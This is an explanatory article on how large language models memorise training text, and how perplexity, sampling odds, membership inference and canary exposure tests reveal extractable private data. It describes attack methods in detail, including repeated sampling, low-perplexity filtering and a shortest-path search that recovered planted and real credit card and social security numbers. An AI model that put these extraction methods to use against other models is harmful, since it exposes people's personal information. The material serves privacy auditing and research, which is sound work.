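# Memorisation in large language models: how low perplexity points to private text that can be extracted

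## What does perplexity measure, and what counts as memorising?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its developers train it on a huge collection of documents, adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers (the model's parameters, or weights) so that the model gives high probability to the words that come next in those documents. Most of what a model retains is general, such as spelling, grammar and facts that thousands of pages repeat. But it can also reproduce certain passages word for word, which researchers call memorisation. This is a privacy problem because a few of those passages contain somebody's name and phone number, a home address or a password, and people who query the model may get such a passage back, whether or not they were looking for it.

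Perplexity measures how predictable a passage is to a given model. Engineers mostly use it to evaluate models, but privacy researchers also use it to look for memorised text. If a passage is far more predictable to a model than its wording would suggest, the model may have memorised it.

### From token probabilities to perplexity

Models work on tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, a model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for". The token "all" gets probability 0.44, "the" gets 0.33, and other candidates get less. Once "all" joins the text the model runs again, and now "the" gets 0.77. So the probability of the two-token continuation "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The same multiplication, known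 as the chain rule of probability, covers a passage of any length:

Pr(x₁, …, xₙ) = Pr(x₁) × Pr(x₂ | x₁) × … × Pr(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it.

Multiply enough numbers below one and the result becomes too small for a computer to store reliably, so software adds logarithms instead. The log-probability of a token is the natural logarithm of its probability: zero for a certain token, and further below zero the less likely the token is. Adding these up gives the log-probability of the passage. That total still has a defect as a measure of predictability, which is that long passages nearly always score worse than short ones. Perplexity removes the effect of length by averaging over tokens. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, the study that recovered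 personal details from the model GPT-2, define it as

P = exp( −(1/n) × [log Pr(x₁) + log Pr(x₂ | x₁) + … + log Pr(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)] )

If a model assigns the four tokens of a passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their product is 1/64, or about 0.016. The log-probabilities sum to −4.16 and average −1.04, so the perplexity is exp(1.04), or about 2.83. Perplexity can be read as the number of equally likely choices per token. A model that gave equal probability to three possible tokens at every step would have a perplexity of exactly 3, so 2.83 corresponds to slightly fewer than three choices. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which requires every token to have had probability 1.

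In an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give two warnings about perplexity. The perplexities of two models are comparable only if the models share a vocabulary. The text used to evaluate a model must also be absent from its training data, since otherwise the perplexity will be "artificially low". Evaluators try to avoid this contamination, but people studying memorisation look for the low perplexity it causes.

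### From perplexity to the chance of getting the text back

To test whether a model can reproduce a passage, researchers split the passage into an opening, called the prefix, and the rest, called the suffix. They give the model the prefix and compare its continuation with the suffix. Each part is commonly 50 tokens long.

Perplexity translates directly into the chance that this works. Averaging logarithms and then exponentiating is the same as taking a root, so the formula above can be rewritten as P = Pr^(−1/n). Apply it to the suffix alone, with every probability conditional on the prefix, and raise both sides to the power −n:

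Pr(whole suffix | prefix) = P^(−n)

If a model generates text by drawing each token according to its probability, it will produce an n-token suffix of perplexity P, complete and without error, with probability P to the power minus n. For fifty tokens:

| Perplexity of the suffix | Typical probability per token | Chance of the whole suffix in one attempt | Average number of attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
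| 1.02 | 98% | 0.37 | about 3 |
| 1.11 | 90% | 0.005 | about 190 |
| 1.5 | 67% | 1.6 in a billion | about 640 million |
| 3 | 33% | 1.4 × 10⁻²⁴ | about 7 × 10²³ |

The exponent makes this scale very steep. A perplexity of 1.5 sounds close to 1, and as a grade for a model it would be spectacular, yet random drawing would essentially never produce the suffix. Values that make verbatim output likely sit within a few hundredths of 1. A famous sentence from *The Great Gatsby* shows what such a case looks like. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, gave the Llama 1 model with 30 billion parameters the first part of the sentence and computed a 35.2% chance that it would produce the remaining 32 tokens exactly. That works out to a perplexity of about 1.03, and to fewer than three attempts on average. (They add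 that the sentence appears all over the web, so the model need not have got it from the book.)

Extracting a text in several attempts is often as useful to an attacker as extracting it in one. An attacker who wants a credit card number, for example, can check each candidate by other means, so needing a dozen attempts makes little difference. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then at least one of m independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^m.

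### Greedy decoding, sampling, and what an outsider can see

Decoding is the step that turns a model's probabilities into text. The identity above assumes decoding by sampling, which draws each token at random in proportion to its probability. Services often adjust the probabilities before sampling. A temperature below 1 concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and a temperature above 1 spreads it more evenly. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. The identity still holds if P is computed from the adjusted probabilities, but under top-k a suffix becomes impossible if any of its tokens falls outside the top k.

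Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time, so the same prefix always yields the same text. Most studies have used it because one query then gives a yes or a no. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, show how that answer can mislead. They gave Pythia 12B, an open research model, a fifty-token prefix from its training data. The correct token ranked first for the first 36 tokens of the suffix, but second for the 37th. Greedy decoding therefore took the wrong token, the rest of the output drifted away from the original, and the test counted the passage as safe. Yet top-k sampling with k = 40 produces the entire suffix 16.2% of the time, or about once in six attempts, which is a perplexity of roughly 1.04 over fifty tokens.

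The error can also go the other way. Suppose each of the fifty tokens in a suffix has probability 0.67. Sampling would need hundreds of millions of attempts to produce the suffix, but greedy decoding returns it on the first try, because a token with more than half the probability always ranks first. Perplexity measures the average over the suffix, which matters for sampling, but it doesn't show whether every token ranks first, which greedy decoding requires.

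What an outsider can measure depends on what the model's operator exposes. If a service returns only text, an investigator can run the same prefix many times and count how often the suffix appears. This works when the chance is one in six but is impractical when it is one in a billion. If token probabilities are available, the investigator can instead feed in the whole passage once, prefix and suffix together, and add the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the actual tokens. Hayes and colleagues compared the two methods on 250 Wikipedia passages, generating 1,000 continuations for each, and the observed frequencies matched the calculated ones. The calculation is always possible for models whose weights are public. Carlini and colleagues assumed an attacker who can obtain probabilities for any text but cannot inspect the weights.

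Scoring a suffix this way requires already having the suffix. This works for an auditor, or for a person checking whether a model has memorised their own address. Someone looking for other people's addresses has to get the model to generate candidates first.

### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

People use these three terms loosely, and sometimes interchangeably.

Memorisation is a fact about the model: it gives a specific training text a higher probability than the text's general predictability explains. The second half of that definition does most of the work. A model will give high probability to the numbers from 1 to 100 in order without having memorised any particular page that lists them. Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, a thesis on memorisation in fine-tuned models, sets out a definition from earlier work that makes the comparison explicit:

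mem(x) = (average performance on x of models trained with x) − (average performance on x of models trained without x)

If performance means log-probability, this is how much having x in the training data raised x's score. Computing it directly requires training many models, which is too expensive for large models. Researchers therefore use substitutes for the second term, such as matched controls, which are comparable texts the model never saw.

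Extraction means getting the model to reproduce a memorised text. Verbatim output alone is not enough to show extraction, because a capable chatbot will repeat a sentence when asked, whether or not the sentence was in its training data. Carlini and colleagues noticed that any string could therefore count as extractable under their formal definition, and avoided this in practice by using only short prefixes.

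Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in the training data (a member) or not (a non-member). Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, argue that near-duplicates should count as members too, since the model still trained on the content even if a comma differs. Unlike the other two terms, membership inference refers to an observer's judgement, which can be wrong.

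If someone has truly extracted a text, the model had memorised it, and if the model had memorised it, the text or a near-duplicate was in the training data. Neither implication works in reverse. Models do not memorise everything they train on, so a text in the training data may have no more than its ordinary probability. A model may also have memorised a text that nobody could sample from it in practice. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with later, unseen books by the same authors, and found that a fifty-token suffix with a probability as low as 10⁻²¹ could still stand out from the results for the unseen books. By the identity, that probability is a perplexity of about 2.6. Sampling such a suffix with 95% confidence would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand per second is nearly seven times the age of the universe. A failed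 extraction is therefore poor evidence that a text was absent from training.

A correct membership verdict does not mean that the text can be extracted either. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran one of the strongest known attacks on a model with 140 million parameters and took the 1,000 texts it ranked as most likely members. Of these, 713 were members, but none could be extracted with meaningful probability. Even the easiest would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. The model was small and was trained on each text only once, so the experiment shows that a text can be correctly identified as a member without being practical to extract, but not how often this happens in a large commercial model.

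*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) describes how an attacker generates a large volume of text and then uses membership inference to pick out the parts that came from the training data. The simplest way to do this is to select the text with low perplexity.

### When memorised text is private

Nothing in these definitions mentions privacy. A model that recites a software licence has memorised it, and nobody is harmed.

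On the narrowest account, the harm is that the model discloses confidential text. Carlini and colleagues give the example of Gmail's autocomplete, which Google trained on users' private messages. If it suggested a unique snippet of one person's email to someone else, that would clearly breach confidentiality.

GPT-2 reproduced one person's name, postal address, email address and phone number, all of which were already online as contact information for a software project. Since the details weren't secret, the researchers who found this explain what is wrong with it using the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. The theory holds that people share information with expectations that belong to a particular setting, and that their privacy is violated when the information flows outside it. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve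 Privacy?*, list five features that determine those expectations: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the principle under which it is passed on. A change in any of these may change the expectation. For example, a maintainer's phone number is on a project page for people with questions about the software, so a chatbot that gives it to a stranger changes both the recipient and the purpose.

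A model trained on public web pages has almost nothing to leak if privacy is only secrecy, but it can do real harm if privacy is contextual integrity. From the second account, Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train only on text explicitly meant for the public. This demanding standard would rule out many ordinary social media posts, which anyone can see but which people often write for their acquaintances. Brown and colleagues argue that consent from individual users would not be an adequate substitute, because people write about each other. In one of their examples, an employee at the energy company Enron shared his wife's social security number to arrange insurance. She did not write the message, and no choice she made about her own data would have removed it.

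Knowing that a record was in the training data can also reveal private information, even if the model reproduces no text. If a hospital trains a model on the records of patients with a particular disease, showing that someone's record was among them reveals that person's diagnosis.

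## Why does training make seen text unusually predictable?

Training directly lowers the perplexity of the training text. At each position in a document, the training program computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. The average loss over a passage is the logarithm of the passage's perplexity. Carlini and colleagues point out that the "optimal" way to minimise this loss is to memorise the next token for every prefix in the training set. Real models do this for some passages but not for most.

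### One training step

A model first gives every token in its vocabulary a score, which can be any number. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. If z is a token's score, the loss is

loss = −z(correct token) + log of the sum of exp(z) over all tokens

The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as each token's score changes. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) derives it as p − 1 for the correct token and p for every other token, where p is the probability the model currently gives that token. Training moves each score against its gradient, so the correct token's score rises in proportion to 1 − p, and every other token's score falls in proportion to its own probability. A surprising correct token therefore gets a stronger push than an expected one, 0.999 at a probability of 0.001 compared with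 only 0.02 at 0.98.

In a toy example, a model has a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens that all start out equally likely. Each time the same prefix appears followed by the same token, training adjusts the tokens' scores directly, with a step size of 1.

| Visits so far | Probability of the correct token | Push at the next visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
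| 6 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 17 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 58 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Each of the first few visits multiplies the token's probability by almost 2.7, and the eighth raises it above one half. After that, the probability rises more slowly because each update shrinks as the token becomes more predictable. It takes 58 visits to reach 98% per token, the level at which random sampling returns a fifty-token suffix about one time in three.

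*Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) analyses a continuous version of this case and finds that a prefix with k equally likely continuations is k times slower to learn at first. A prefix with only one continuation in the training data, such as a full name always followed by that person's phone number, is therefore learned fastest at first.

Nobody should read eight visits as an estimate for a real model. Real training adjusts parameters, not scores, and every prediction shares those parameters. A step that helps one passage also shifts the model's predictions for other passages, and their steps may undo it. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, write the effect of an update on the loss of a passage as a product of three quantities:

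change in loss = −(sensitivity of the passage) × (size of the update) × (alignment)

Sensitivity is how strongly the passage's loss reacts when the parameters move. Alignment is the cosine of an angle, and it is positive when the update points in a direction that lowers the passage's loss. In the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, an update computed from a passage aligned with that same passage at 0.3 to 0.4 if the model had memorised it and it occurred more than five times in the training data. The figure was about 0.25 for memorised passages that occurred up to five times, and about 0.18 for passages the model had not memorised. So one exposure does more for some passages than for others. (The groups had only 32 passages each, and Eichin and colleagues had to simulate the updates from saved copies of the model, without the optimiser's original state.)

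### Why a phone number differs from a phrase

Suppose a web page says "please call me on" and then gives a ten-digit phone number. Training on many other pages that contain the opening words has already made them probable, so training on this page changes their probability little. General knowledge lets the model expect a digit but not which one, so each digit has a probability of about 0.1 and a loss of 2.3 (assuming one token per digit and ignoring the help that area codes provide). No rule of grammar or arithmetic connects the person's name with the number, so the model can lower the loss further only by storing the digits. If it does, their perplexity falls from about 10 towards 1, which training on unrelated text would not have caused.

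Models can find ordinary text easier to memorise than random text, even though training pushes harder on random text. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024) tested this by continuing the training of Pythia models with new passages mixed in, some intact and some with their tokens shuffled. Perplexity fell faster on the shuffled passages that the models memorised than on the originals, but in all but one of the settings the models recited longer stretches of the originals. The toy case suggests why. A surprising token's log-probability rises fastest but also starts lowest, and the model can recite a passage only once every token in it has become likely enough. By the same reasoning, a few unpredictable digits inside predictable wording should be easier to memorise than a page of gibberish, because the model has less to store.

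Evidence from fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset) also suggests that models memorise text in more than one way. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) sorts memorised sequences into four categories by their loss before fine-tuning and by how far one training step lowers it. Some sequences had a loss below 0.1 before fine-tuning. Others had among the largest relative drops in the data. In another category, the first step lowered the loss less than it did for most sequences with a similar initial loss, which made these sequences hard to tell from text the model never memorised.

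### Why a small average gap proves little

Engineers usually look for overfitting by comparing a model's average loss on its training text with its average loss on unseen text, called the test loss. A training loss far below the test loss means that the model has fitted peculiarities of its training data. GPT-2 went through its 40 gigabytes of training text about twelve times, yet its training loss was only about 10% below its test loss. Carlini and colleagues still extracted hundreds of training passages from it. They report that many people had assumed, from such small gaps, that large language models would not leak their training data.

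A model can memorise some passages almost perfectly while its average loss barely changes. Suppose a corpus contains ten million passages of equal length with an average loss of 3 per token, which is a perplexity of about 20. The model memorises 10,000 of them so well that their loss drops to 0.02, a perplexity of 1.02. The average loss over the corpus falls by 10,000 × 2.98 / 10,000,000, or about 0.003, which is a tenth of one percent and too small to notice. So although a large gap between training and test loss shows that a model has memorised something, a small gap doesn't rule out strong memorisation of particular passages.

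Measurements on individual passages, however, show that the Pythia models began memorising while they were still learning general patterns. Eichin and colleagues found that the loss on passages the model would eventually memorise separated from the loss on comparison passages within the first 1% of training. By step 10,000, about 7% of the way through, the one-billion-parameter model already ranked the correct token first at more than 80% of positions in the memorised passages. Its performance on a test of basic grammar was only just levelling off then.

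Loss can also reveal memorisation that a recitation test misses. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained a family of open models after inserting selected texts into the training data a known number of times. Their model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, had measurably lower loss on Wikipedia passages inserted four times than on passages left out. A difference in exact recall appeared only at sixteen or more insertions.

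### Does learning require memorising?

Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that, for some kinds of data, a training method cannot reach the best possible accuracy if it learns only general patterns and memorises no individual records.

Feldman studies classification, in which an algorithm learns to attach a label such as "bird" to each example. Each class is a mixture of subpopulations, for instance particular species photographed from particular angles. A few are common and many are rare. In a dataset of n examples, some subpopulations will appear exactly once. If such a subpopulation makes up about 1/n of all data, more examples of it will probably turn up later, and memorising the label of the first will help classify them. If it is far rarer than that, memorising the label does little for accuracy. One example isn't enough to distinguish the two cases, so the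 algorithm has to memorise both kinds of label to avoid losing accuracy on the more common subpopulations.

The theorem puts a price on refusing:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (expected number of single examples the model gets wrong)

Here τ is the average frequency of a subpopulation, given that exactly one example of it appeared. Feldman considers a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 possible items whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples appear once. Each of these that the model fails to fit adds at least 0.47/n to the error, where n is the number of examples. With ten classes, the optimal error is about 15%, and an algorithm that fits these examples poorly does about 7 percentage points worse.

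This result depends on three assumptions. The distribution must have a long tail, with a substantial share of the data in subpopulations whose frequency is near 1/n; otherwise τ is negligible. The algorithm must be unable to infer the label of a single example from the rest of the data. The model's prediction for one member of a subpopulation must also carry over to other members, which Feldman calls coupling.

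Feldman's theorem is also about labels. A model can learn that a photograph shows a bird without storing the photograph, and the theorem does not imply that a language model must store a paragraph word for word. The theory does not fit phone numbers well. Nothing else in the data helps predict a phone number, but knowing it helps predict other text only if the same number appears again. It is usually one of Feldman's useless cases, which an algorithm may store because it cannot identify them as useless.

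Evidence from language is mixed. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test Feldman's theory on language tasks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, counts that work as support but calls it unclear how far results on the need for memorisation apply to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that models can combine rare items they have memorised to handle new cases. Huang and colleagues object that the passages language models reproduce are neither rare nor noisy. In their sample, 94% of the sequences that the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model had memorised occurred at least once in every five million training examples. Feldman's argument is a good reason to expect that some memorisation improves accuracy, but a much weaker reason to think that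 a language model needs to hold long passages verbatim.

### How much a model can hold

Useful or not, memorised text takes up room. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much room there is by training models on sequences with no patterns at all. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Since 2,048 is 2¹¹, each token carries 11 bits of information and each sequence carries 704. A model can beat chance on such data only by storing it. After training, Morris and colleagues used the model's probabilities to calculate how many bits someone with access to the model would still need to write down the dataset, and subtracted:

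bits memorised = (number of sequences × 704) − (sum of −log₂ Pr(sequence))

Bits express perplexity on a base-2 logarithmic scale. A random token has a perplexity of 2,048 if the model has stored nothing about it and 1 if the model has memorised it perfectly, a difference of 11 bits.

When the measurement was repeated with larger and larger datasets, models with enough capacity memorised the small ones completely. Past a certain dataset size, the total amount memorised levelled off at a value roughly proportional to the number of parameters, about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These models had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, and the figures are lower bounds because training may not find the most efficient way to store the data.

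Other set-ups give lower numbers. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits per parameter with random labels. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) estimated 0.5 to 1 bits per parameter with random binary sequences, counting a sequence only once the model predicted 90% of its tokens. The figure also depends on the amount of training. Earlier work on invented biographies, cited in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026), found 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact and 1 bit after 100.

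Basareh and colleagues think that most earlier experiments trained too briefly and tuned too little. With up to 40,000 exposures per fact, they found that the width a model needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so a slightly wider model could hold many more. However, their largest dataset had only 49,920 facts, and their models had a separate row of parameters for every name in it, so the number of rows grew with the data. A file cannot hold more random information than it has bits, so the extra facts must have been using those parameters. The result is a good reason to distrust any single figure for bits per parameter, but a model's size still limits how much it can memorise.

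Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity is about 29 billion bits (3.6 gigabytes), or 0.002 bits per training token. Suppose storing an ordinary token takes 3 bits beyond what general patterns supply. The model could then hold at most about 10 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of its training data. But a random ten-digit number takes only 33 bits, so a million of them would use about a thousandth of the capacity, not counting the bits needed to link each one to a name. Limited capacity therefore prevents a model from memorising its whole corpus, but does almost nothing to stop it from memorising the phone numbers in it.

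Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary web text stored less and less about individual sequences once the dataset outgrew the models' capacity. With enough data, the models completed training sequences correctly no more often than unseen ones, so the general predictability of the text explained all the correct completions. But they had first removed every duplicate, and the result describes the average sequence, so it doesn't cover a passage that recurs many times in an ordinary web corpus.

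### Where the text is stored

Most large language models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers and feed-forward layers, also called MLPs. Attention layers use parallel units called heads to bring information from earlier tokens to the current position. Feed-forward layers then process the result at each position separately.

Nguyen and colleagues separated the roles of the MLP and attention in a one-layer transformer. They trained it on one set of random sequences and then on a second set, after which it could no longer predict the first. When they restored the MLP weights saved before the switch and kept the newer attention weights, accuracy on the first set rose above chance again, because the MLP had stored those particular sequences. Attention supplied the context that distinguished them. Using only the attention output, a simple classifier could identify which of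 1,000 unfamiliar sequences the model was reading more than 80% of the time.

Memorisation is harder to locate in models of real language. Eichin and colleagues found the strongest alignment between memorised passages and their own updates in the MLPs, especially in the lower layers. But most of the parameters whose removal stopped the recitation were in attention layers, and in models of up to one billion parameters, disabling a single attention head was enough. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) likewise reports that pruning redundant heads suppresses verbatim recall in Pythia and GPT-2 XL. These attention results don't rule out storage in the MLPs, because disabling a component that retrieval depends on will stop the recitation even if the text is stored elsewhere.

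*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) separated a model's weights by curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends as the weights move in a given direction. A memorised passage is sensitive to a few directions specific to that passage. These directions look flat when curvature is averaged over many passages, because each affects so little text, while directions that many passages use stay curved. Removing the flat directions from three MLP layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model, cut exact recall of memorised passages from 99.9% to 3.4%. Logical reasoning kept 95% to 106% of its original score, but answering factual questions from memory fell to between 74% and 86% of its original score, and arithmetic to between 66% and 74%. Verbatim recall evidently relies on some of the same weight directions as factual recall and arithmetic.

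Huang and colleagues reach a similar view by a different method. In prefixes that trigger a recitation, they replaced the model's internal state at individual tokens with states from unrelated text. Some recited tokens changed, but others stayed the same because the model could predict them from the words just before. So the model stores only part of a recited passage and rebuilds the rest through ordinary language modelling.

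### Forgetting during training

Unlike in the toy case, real training puts millions of other passages between visits to the same text, and their updates weaken what the model has stored. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) found in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* that each encounter with a fact raises its probability, and that the gain then decays following a power law in the number of training steps. They also found that models trained on duplicated data forgot faster.

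A model usually memorises little from seeing a text once. Huang and colleagues inserted a passage once into the training of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. Recall of the passage peaked 25 to 100 steps later, at about 12 tokens when each batch (the group of examples behind each update) held 128 examples. Larger batches led to less recall, and Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024. When they examined rare sequences that the model seemed to have memorised from very few occurrences, they found templates, number series and slight variants of more common text. Nguyen and colleagues found that a model could memorise some 100-bit sequences after a single exposure, but that model had trained only on random sequences and had become faster at memorising them as training went on.

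Models forget some memorised passages more readily than others. Eichin and colleagues found that updates from other data kept weakening the model's memory of passages that occur often, so the model needed the repeats to restore them. The same updates had little effect on memorised passages that occur five times or fewer. This may explain how a model can retain a rare passage, although Huang and colleagues' findings raise the possibility that some of these passages only appear to be rare.

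Whether a model memorises a text therefore depends partly on when the text appears in training. Wei and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter models with the inserted texts confined to one part of the run. The finished model had not memorised texts that appeared only in the first quarter, but when the texts appeared only in the last quarter, more of them could be extracted than when the same texts were spread over the whole run. Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, observed the same tendency in image, speech and language models, and concluded that examples seen early may gain some privacy at the expense of those seen later. They also showed that in the worst case a model can retain an example forever, so appearing early in training does not guarantee that a particular record will be forgotten.

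## What do planted secrets show?

Measuring memorisation requires knowing how probable a text would have been if the model had never trained on it, which is hard to determine for real text. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem by creating the secret themselves. They inserted a randomly chosen number into the training data, then checked whether the trained model gave it a higher probability than the other numbers they could have chosen. They called the planted secret a canary, after the canary in a coal mine.

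### The test, step by step

The tester chooses a format with blanks, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits, and fills the blanks at random. The original example used 281265017. The tester adds the sentence to the training data, once or many times, and trains a model with exactly the settings intended for the real model, since changing them can change how much it memorises. The tester then puts each of the billion possible numbers into the blanks and sorts the resulting sentences by perplexity.

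Carlini and colleagues ran this on a model with about 600,000 parameters that predicted text one character at a time. Its training data was the Penn Treebank, 5 megabytes of financial news. They scored each sentence by its total log-perplexity, which is the sum of −log₂ of the probabilities, without averaging. All the candidates have the same length, so the order is the same as for ordinary perplexity. These were some of the top scores:

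| Number in the sentence | Log-perplexity in bits | How much less likely than the canary |
|---|---|---|
| 281265017 (planted) | 14.63 | – |
| 281265117 | 18.56 | 15 times |
| 281265011 | 19.01 | 21 times |
| 286265117 | 20.65 | 65 times |
| 528126501 | 20.88 | 76 times |

Each bit is a factor of two, so the 3.93-bit gap between the canary and the runner-up means the canary is 2^3.93, or about 15, times likelier. The runners-up also resemble the planted number. Three of them differ from it in only one or two digits, and 528126501 is the same sequence shifted one place to the right. If 281265017 had ranked first by luck, we would not expect such similar numbers to rank just below it.

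Drawing the secret at random separates memorisation from predictability. Any decent model of English gives "Mary had a little lamb" a lower perplexity than "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data. The difference between their perplexities would therefore reflect English more than the training data. But no rule of English or arithmetic makes 281265017 a more likely ending than 281265018. A model may still be biased towards some numbers, such as those with repeated digits, but a number drawn at random is no more likely to benefit from that bias than any other.

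### Reading an exposure score

Someone guessing the number without the model would need about half a billion attempts on average. Someone with access to the model can try the candidates in order of perplexity, and will reach the canary after as many guesses as its rank. Exposure expresses this saving in bits (leaving out a constant of one bit):

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the planted secret)

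In the example, log₂(1,000,000,000) is 29.9 and log₂(1) is 0, so the exposure is about 30, the highest possible for nine digits. A canary ranked 1,000th would score about 20. The maximum depends on the format, so a four-digit code cannot score above 13.3 however well the model has memorised it. Exposures from studies that use different formats are therefore not directly comparable.

A canary that the model has not memorised is equally likely to land anywhere in the list, so its exposure is usually above zero, which is the score for last place. Jagielski (2023) calculates in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* that unmemorised canaries have a median exposure of 1 and a mean of about 1.44, and that a quarter of them score 2 or more. One canary with an exposure of 3 is therefore weak evidence of memorisation, since one unmemorised canary in eight would score at least as high.

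Scoring a billion candidates is feasible with a tiny model but takes a lot of compute with a large one, so testers usually estimate the rank. One way is to score a random sample of alternatives and count how many beat the canary. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) uses 256 alternatives, which caps a sampled exposure at 8 bits. The other way is to fit a smooth curve to the sampled scores and calculate how much of the curve lies below the canary's score. This can give exposures above the true maximum, which helps distinguish a narrow lead from a wide one. However, it relies on the curve's shape where the tester may have no samples.

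Jagielski also expresses exposure in terms of membership inference. Suppose the median canary in a set has an exposure of 10. A rule that labels a text as training data whenever its perplexity is below that canary's will catch half the canaries and wrongly flag about one in a thousand unplanted texts. Differential privacy limits the ratio between those two rates to e^ε, where a smaller ε is a stronger guarantee, so ε is at least ln 2 × (10 − 1), or about 6.2, before allowing for sampling error. If the tester planted each canary several times, this bound must be divided by the number of copies.

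### First in the ranking but missing from the output

In the nine-digit experiment, the model assigned the highest probability to 0 as the next character after "The random number is". The canary's number begins with 2, so greedy decoding would have got the first digit wrong.

For example, suppose the model gives 0 a probability of 0.3 as the first digit and 2 a probability of 0.1. After 0, every digit is equally likely at each of the remaining eight positions, so any particular number starting with 0 has a total probability of 3 in a billion. The canary starts with 2, and each of its remaining digits has a probability of 0.5, so its total probability is about 4 in 10,000. The canary is more than 100,000 times more likely than any particular number starting with 0, but greedy decoding never reaches it because it picks 0 as the first digit.

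A person who already knows the first digits doesn't have this problem. In another experiment, Carlini and colleagues planted the sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120". When they gave the model the sentence up to "078-", greedy decoding produced the rest.

Someone who can see the model's probabilities can also search for the number without knowing any of it. The search keeps a list of partial numbers and their log-perplexities, and always extends the one with the lowest log-perplexity. Adding a digit never lowers this value, so the first complete number to have the lowest value on the list is the most likely one overall. This method is Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm. For one memorised nine-digit canary, the search took about 100,000 queries instead of a billion.

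Carlini and colleagues used this search to test whether exposure predicts extraction. They trained many models with nine-digit canaries to the same test accuracy but with different exposures. The search always recovered the canary when its estimated exposure was above 33, and never when it was below 31. Both figures exceed the true maximum of 30 because they are estimates from the fitted curve, so the canary had to be clearly more likely than the other candidates to be recovered. The search also required knowing the canary's format and seeing the model's probabilities, and many services provide neither.

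### What the small networks memorised

Exposure rose early in training. When the model was trained on a tenth of the Penn Treebank, exposure jumped each time the canary appeared and drifted in between, reaching 3 after one pass through the data and 8 after three. In a run on a twentieth of the Treebank, exposure peaked at the tenth pass, when test loss was lowest. The model then began to overfit, but exposure rose no further. Memorisation happened alongside useful learning, much as later researchers observed in the Pythia models.

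Planted numbers might have been unusually easy to memorise, so Carlini and colleagues also looked for secrets that were already in the data. Enron employees had put credit card and social security numbers in emails that a US regulator later released. The researchers trained a separate model on the emails of each of several such employees. They report exposures from 10 to 52 for ten secrets, and even an exposure of 10 puts a secret in the top thousandth of its candidates. Their search recovered three of the ten, two credit card numbers and one social security number.

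Training choices that barely affected accuracy strongly affected exposure. In one network, increasing the batch size from 16 to 128 examples raised exposure from 9.0 to 32.5 at a similar test loss. (Huang and colleagues found the opposite in Pythia, but they inserted their passage only once, whereas these networks were trained on the canary again in every pass.) A developer can therefore train several versions of a model and choose one that memorises less without giving up accuracy.

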